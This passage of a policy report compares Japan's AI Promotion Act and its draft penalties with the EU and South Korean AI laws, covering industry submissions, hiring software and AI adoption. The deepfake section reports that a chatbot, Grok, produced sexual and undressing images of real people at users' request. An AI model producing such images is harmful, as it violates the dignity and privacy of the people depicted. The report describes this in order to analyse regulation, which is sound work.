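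Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, reports maximum penalties of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies and a year in prison for individuals. He also reports that officials could inspect premises and name companies that disobeyed recommendations or orders. Neither the working group's outline of 18 November nor Jiji's report of the 27th included amounts, so the figures remain unconfirmed. If they are right, the fine would be small for the largest AI companies, which might worry more about an order or being publicly named.

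The government is still drafting the bill and wants to finish soon. Faisal expects it to go to the Diet in the 2027 ordinary session, which normally opens in January.

### What AI companies asked for

On 11 November, the working group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office withheld Sakana AI's and OpenAI's papers.

Anthropic's Japanese arm supported binding rules. It called voluntary efforts by AI developers "insufficient" and favoured clear requirements and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. The requirements could include reporting serious incidents and submitting a risk report every six months. Anthropic also wanted countries to accept one another's model evaluations and reports, and suggested that reports under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process should count towards any duty Japan imposes.

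Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that companies would have to meet before releasing a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit with existing cyber incident reporting and cover only cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. But the working group considered it essential that the government could collect information quickly when serious harm was likely, as well as after it had occurred. That would remove one of the weaknesses members had found in Article 16, at least for the companies and risks the amendment covers.

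SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer, was mainly concerned about competition. It argued that if the rules did not apply to services run from abroad, the cost of safety would fall on companies in Japan. It also asked the government to request only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. The outline largely met these requests, since it covered foreign services and included a commitment to handle confidential information carefully. But a fine would still be hard to collect from a foreign company with no staff or assets in Japan.

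Google likewise wanted safety standards to apply regardless of a company's size or home country, and to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are difficult for the draft to address because, as a working group member pointed out, it may be impossible to tell who developed them.

### Would the amendment help victims of deepfakes?

The draft would do little about sexual deepfakes. X might well count as a provider of advanced AI, but the proposed safety duties concern cyberattacks, weapons and unexpected behaviour. A chatbot that undresses someone in a photograph at a user's request falls under none of these. If Grok produced the same images after the amendment took effect, the government would probably have to rely on Article 16 again, and X could again fail to reply without facing a penalty under the Act. The draft would not cover many small "undressing"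 apps at all, because they have neither the general capabilities nor the number of users it requires.

Keeping the amendment narrow has some advantages. The risks it covers could injure or kill many people, and a short list of duties is easier for companies to understand and for officials to enforce. The working group also thought existing criminal law could reach users of AI more easily than providers. But that argument is weaker for deepfakes, since existing criminal law does not cover every sexual image made without consent, and prosecuting one user does not stop a generator from producing the same kind of image for another.

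Fukuoka argues for specialised statutes. The Diet could use these, rather than the AI Promotion Act, to make it an offence to create or share a sexual deepfake of a real person without consent, and to require providers of image generators to take reasonable steps to prevent such deepfakes. NAFCA's proposed personal right would also let ordinary people bring their own claims, which stronger publicity rights for celebrities would not do.

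## How do analysts compare Japan's law with those of the EU and South Korea?

Analysts usually rank the EU's AI Act as the strictest of the three laws and Japan's AI Promotion Act as the lightest, with South Korea's AI Basic Act in between. The texts of the laws support this ranking, but as of December 2026 the laws differ less in practice, because the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems and South Korea is putting off most investigations and fines.

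| | Japan | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law regulates | No specific type of AI | Banned uses, high-risk systems, general-purpose models, transparency | High-impact, generative and high-performance AI |
| Who has duties | Mainly the government; businesses must cooperate with it | Providers of AI and organisations that use it | Companies that develop AI or offer services based on it |
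| Maximum fine | None | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won (about $21,000) |
| Enforcer | None; ministries give advice | National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Dates | Fully in force since 1 September 2025 | In stages from February 2025 to August 2028 | In force since 22 January 2026; most fines deferred for at least a year |

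The EU made the delay through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The EU said technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up authorities, and keeping the original date would have cost companies too much. Much of the AI Act already applies, however. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists prohibitions from February 2025, duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, and transparency rules and the start of enforcement from August 2026.

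South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced the grace period for fines before the law took effect, in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. The grace period runs until at least January 2027. The US government's International Trade Administration says the ministry is also deferring most investigations. According to the Korean news site Digital Today, the ministry will make exceptions for deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation.

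### Software that screens job applicants

As a member of the study group, Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University, emphasized the risks of software that employers use to read job applications and rank the applicants. He set out his objections in lecture slides, *AI法案とAI制度研究会* (2025), a few weeks after the cabinet approved the bill.

Hirano considered these tools inaccurate, opaque and unaccountable. One example he gave was a system that predicted success for applicants who were called Jared and had played lacrosse at high school. Such a correlation may exist in a company's records, but it doesn't show that either fact makes someone good at the job. Vendors claim that other tools can predict success from the way applicants play a game. They treat their methods as trade secrets, so independent researchers can't repeat the analysis and look for errors. An employer that can't see how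 the software reached a score also can't properly explain a rejection to the applicant.

Hirano supported the argument with two US cases, neither of them about hiring. In Houston, a school district used an algorithm called EVAAS to rate teachers, and those with the lowest ratings lost their jobs. The vendor, SAS, kept the code secret from the teachers and the district, so neither could check the scores. In Michigan, a state agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. He put its error rate at 93%.

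In the 2017 Houston case, the court allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial, and the parties then settled. The court did not find the use of EVAAS unconstitutional, although Hirano described the ruling that way. The Michigan appeal in 2019 also only allowed the claimants to continue their case. Both cases concerned public bodies, which must follow fair procedures under the US Constitution. They show how an unexplained score can harm people, but they don't establish that a private employer must explain its scores.

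Hirano also thought AI was poorly suited to decisions that require discretion, because it misses context and cannot use information that nobody has recorded as data. He gave the example of a baseball umpire who chose not to penalise a pitcher for taking too long just after Shohei Ohtani had reached a record. An employer might similarly excuse a gap in a CV after hearing the reason for it.

**In the EU**, screening software is high-risk because it falls under the AI Act's employment category. From December 2027, the vendor will have to manage the software's risks, document how it works, maintain a quality system and design the software so that people can oversee it. The employer will have to assign competent staff to oversee it and tell applicants that it is being used. These duties address most of Hirano's objections, but a vendor that starts selling its software before the deadline can keep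 selling the same version without meeting the new rules, unless it significantly changes the design. The EU already bans most software that infers emotions in the workplace, which probably rules out a tool that scores an applicant's enthusiasm in a video interview.

**In South Korea**, the law classes hiring as a high-impact use of AI. A vendor of hiring AI must have a risk management plan, explain results as far as is technically possible, protect users and provide for human oversight. It must also tell customers that the product uses AI. The law firm Shin & Kim explains that these duties apply to companies that offer such AI, so most of them probably don't apply to an employer that only uses purchased software for its own recruitment. A vendor would not be fined immediately for a poor risk management plan. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists the failures that can lead to a fine, including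 not notifying users and disobeying a corrective order, but poor risk management itself is not on the list.

**In Japan**, Article 7 requires both the vendor and the employer to cooperate with government measures, and the government's guidelines apply to both. White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* summarises the guidelines' general advice as assessing risks, involving the people affected, managing the system throughout its life and responding quickly to problems. The Act doesn't require either company to test whether the software is accurate or to tell applicants about it. Japanese employment law does prohibit sex discrimination in recruitment, and other rules limit the personal information an employer can collect. But a tool could comply with all of these rules and still favour applicants for an irrelevant reason, such as being called Jared.

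Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains in CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action* that EU authorities can act when a company fails to follow a required process, whereas Japanese authorities generally act after a harmful outcome. Hiring is a difficult case for Japan's approach because rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them, let alone that it made a mistake, so the authorities may never learn of the harm.

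Habuka attributes part of the difference to culture. He thinks Europeans see AI strictly as a tool and object to it judging people, while Japanese people are more comfortable with humans and AI as equals. But the Japanese government warned against relying too much on AI in its 2019 principles for human-centred AI, which are quoted in Hirano's slides. Hirano's objections are also close to European ones. A preference for existing labour law explains Japan's choice at least as well as culture does.

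### Why Japan chose a lighter law

The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, calls Japan's law "innovation-first". In its analysis, the Japanese government deliberately avoided strict rules to encourage investment and experimentation. It sees the EU's law as mainly precautionary, and South Korea's as an attempt to promote an industry while regulating its riskier uses. It argues that Japan, the EU and South Korea all want responsible AI and disagree mostly about how to achieve it.

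The Forum says companies might develop AI wherever the rules are lightest, but customers might also come to value compliance with EU law as a sign of quality. It cautions that data, computing power and skilled workers affect investment too. The EU's rules apply to systems sold in its market, so a Japanese vendor that wants European customers must meet them wherever it develops its software. That reduces the advantage of a light law at home, except for companies that sell mainly in Japan.

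Habuka and the Forum, which worked from a machine translation, both describe businesses' duty to cooperate as a duty to make an effort, but Article 7 uses the word "must". The error makes the Act look slightly weaker than it is, though in practice the wording matters less than the lack of a penalty.

Habuka's earlier paper for CSIS, *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, appeared in February 2025, three weeks after the final version of the study group's interim report. In it, Habuka explains why Japan moved away from the binding rules for large AI models that the governing Liberal Democratic Party and the government's AI strategy team had favoured in early 2024. By the end of that year, Donald Trump had won the US presidential election and Europeans were worrying that regulation had damaged their competitiveness. The Liberal Democratic Party had also lost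 its majority in Japan's lower house, which made an ambitious bill harder to pass. Habuka adds that AI mostly amplifies existing risks, and that experts still lacked good ways to assess the safety of advanced models.

He also gives some weight to Trump's repeal of the previous US policy on AI, but the repeal came almost four weeks after the study group published its draft, too late to explain the proposal. The US election and Japan's own election are more plausible influences, though both took place only shortly before officials had an outline of the bill.

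Habuka thought the light approach reasonable but called the study group discussions behind it closed and non-transparent, and wanted a wider range of people to take part in future. He worried that start-ups would lack the staff to manage risks on their own, and asked the government to help them with legal interpretations, testing methods and model contracts. He also worried that companies might attract criticism for what they disclosed to the government, while those that refused to share information attracted none.

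According to the paper, members of the Diet were concerned that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, had described islands claimed by both Japan and China as Chinese territory. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba replied that the government was preparing a law under which it would first give guidance and then take stronger measures if guidance failed. The Act provides for guidance but does not specify any stronger measures against companies. The draft amendment would add them for providers of advanced AI.

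### South Korea's middle course

South Korea's law combines promotion with duties. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* lists support for research, data infrastructure, training, start-ups and expansion abroad. Much of this support resembles provisions in Japan's Act. Shin & Kim reported that amendments scheduled for July 2026 added more promotion, including measures to increase public-sector use of AI. South Korea also has a high-level strategy council, like Japan's headquarters. The main difference is that South Korea's ministry can investigate companies, order changes and suspend a dangerous service.

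Korea has also tried to solve the problem of enforcing rules against foreign businesses, which worried companies and officials in Japan. A foreign AI company may have to appoint a representative in Korea if its total revenue reaches 1 trillion won (about $662 million), its AI revenue reaches 10 billion won, or it has a million daily users there. The representative is legally responsible for answering the government's questions. The Japanese Act has no such requirement, so officials may have nobody in the country to contact when a foreign company ignores them.

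The fines are unlikely to worry a large company. The reported maximum fine in Japan's draft amendment, if correct, would be about thirty times Korea's, but it would apply to a much narrower group of companies. As in Korea, the government would order a company to improve before fining it for disobeying.

Small companies can find a law burdensome even when the fines are low. The Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) cited a Startup Alliance survey in which 98% of Korean AI start-ups had no practical system for complying with the country's AI law shortly before it took effect. This partly supports Japanese businesses' preference for guidelines. But the survey measured preparation, not costs or lost investment, and a start-up with no high-impact product may have had little to prepare. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* found that many implementation problems remained after nearly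 13 months of preparation, and questioned whether the law could keep pace with the technology.

### Is the EU strict and Japan lax?

Some comparisons, including *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), say that Japan has no binding rules on AI. Yet the same paper lists Japanese statutes on personal data, digital platforms and copyright that affect AI companies. Breaking one of these laws has the same consequences whether or not the company used AI. But the EU also has laws on data protection, copyright and product safety, and its AI Act adds duties to them. Counting existing laws for Japan but not for the EU would make the gap between their regulations look smaller than it is.

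Japan's older rules could be stricter on AI than a new AI law. Many required a person to inspect something by eye or be present on site, which effectively prohibited companies from using AI instead. Habuka reports that by May 2025 the government had revised 7,983 of 8,162 such rules. The revisions often left it unclear what kind of AI is good enough to replace a person and who is liable if it fails. Companies may therefore hesitate to use AI even where the law now permits it.

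Guidelines can also have more force in Japan than their legal status suggests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that Japan's 2026 guideline on government procurement of AI was written almost entirely as requirements, although it creates no legally enforceable duty. A Japanese interviewee said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", though this is one person's account. Companies that want government contracts have a practical reason to comply, but the pressure is much weaker on a company that sells nothing to the Japanese government.

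The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* similarly rejects the description of Japan as "hands-off". It argues that the system works because government and industry cooperate and companies are accountable to society. The World Economic Forum's *Global leadership, local action* (2026) also presents Japan as an example for other countries, but it recommends standard reporting, certification and incentives to make companies apply ethical standards more consistently. Admirers of the system often assume that companies comply voluntarily, and these measures would let outsiders check.

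The EU has softened parts of its law. Its July amendment replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that support their understanding. It also moved most requirements for AI in machinery into the existing law on machines. This is closer to Japan's preference for rules by sector, but the requirements will still be binding.

Since 2 December 2026, the same amendment has also banned AI systems made to produce sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. The ban covers general image generators too, if they foreseeably produce such deepfakes and lack reasonable safeguards. Japan places no comparable duty on developers. The EU's ban applies only to realistic images of intimate parts or sexual acts, so it would not cover a picture of an adult edited into a bikini, like many of those that Grok produced in January.

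Japan is also looking to loosen some rules while it prepares to tighten others. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reported on 29 November 2026 that a government council was looking for regulations that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, and planned to finish its recommendations around May 2027. Two days earlier, the government had outlined penalties for providers of advanced AI.

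### Has promotion increased the use of AI?

In a review for the journal *Risk Sciences*, Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo examined what Japan's approach had achieved. The journal's publisher, KeAi Publishing, summarised the findings in October 2026 in *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*. The researchers argue that the Japanese government worried less about the dangers of AI than about the consequences of not using it. Japan is short of workers in farming, nursing, construction, retail and logistics. Many of its industrial computer systems are old, and the engineers who maintain them are close to retirement.

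The researchers' surveys in several countries also found that Japanese respondents scored among the highest on tests of knowledge about AI but had the least confidence in their own understanding. Wang and Yokoyama conclude that people in Japan are reluctant to trust AI rather than opposed to accepting it. If so, evidence that particular systems are reliable may increase the use of AI more than further lessons on how it works.

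They found that personal use of generative AI had risen sharply since the Act passed, and that the share of companies trying AI had approached international levels. But small and medium-sized companies were as far behind large ones in deploying it as before, and companies still rated their progress in digital transformation near the bottom of the scale. Wang explains that promotion makes it cheaper to try AI, but that replacing old systems and reorganising work takes money, technical staff and management authority, which promotion does not provide and small companies are short of.

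Other evidence supports this explanation. In *Bridging the AI Gap* (2025), a survey by the consultancy Access Partnership, 33% of small organisations considered themselves aware of AI's potential benefits, compared with 74% of large ones. The survey appeared in the month the Act came fully into force, so it shows the starting position rather than the Act's results. Daiwa Institute of Research's *Trustworthy AI Is the Goal in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) found that small companies' slow move to digital systems had left much of Japanese industry without good data. A company with paper records can give its staff a chatbot but will struggle to automate ordering or stock control.

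The Act probably did not cause much of the rise in use. KeAi's summary gives no figures, and its comparison of Japan before and after the Act cannot separate the law's effect from that of better and cheaper AI. The government adopted its first plan under the Act only in December 2025, so that plan's measures cannot explain any earlier increase. Use was also growing abroad, and Japan's gap with other growing countries had widened by 2025 even though its large companies were adopting AI quickly, according to Japan's Cabinet Office (2026). This is compatible with the review's finding on trials, since more companies can try AI without using it widely. Comparing companies that received government support with similar ones that did not would show more about what the Act has achieved.

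Wang and Yokoyama also warn that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare but severe events. A company's good record in ordinary years is little evidence that it has prepared for a disaster, and damage to its reputation comes too late to prevent one. They worry that a law built around promotion could make it harder to introduce regulation later. They see some protection in the Basic Plan, which the government revises every year and can change without returning to the Diet. But a plan cannot create penalties, so imposing them would require amending the Act.
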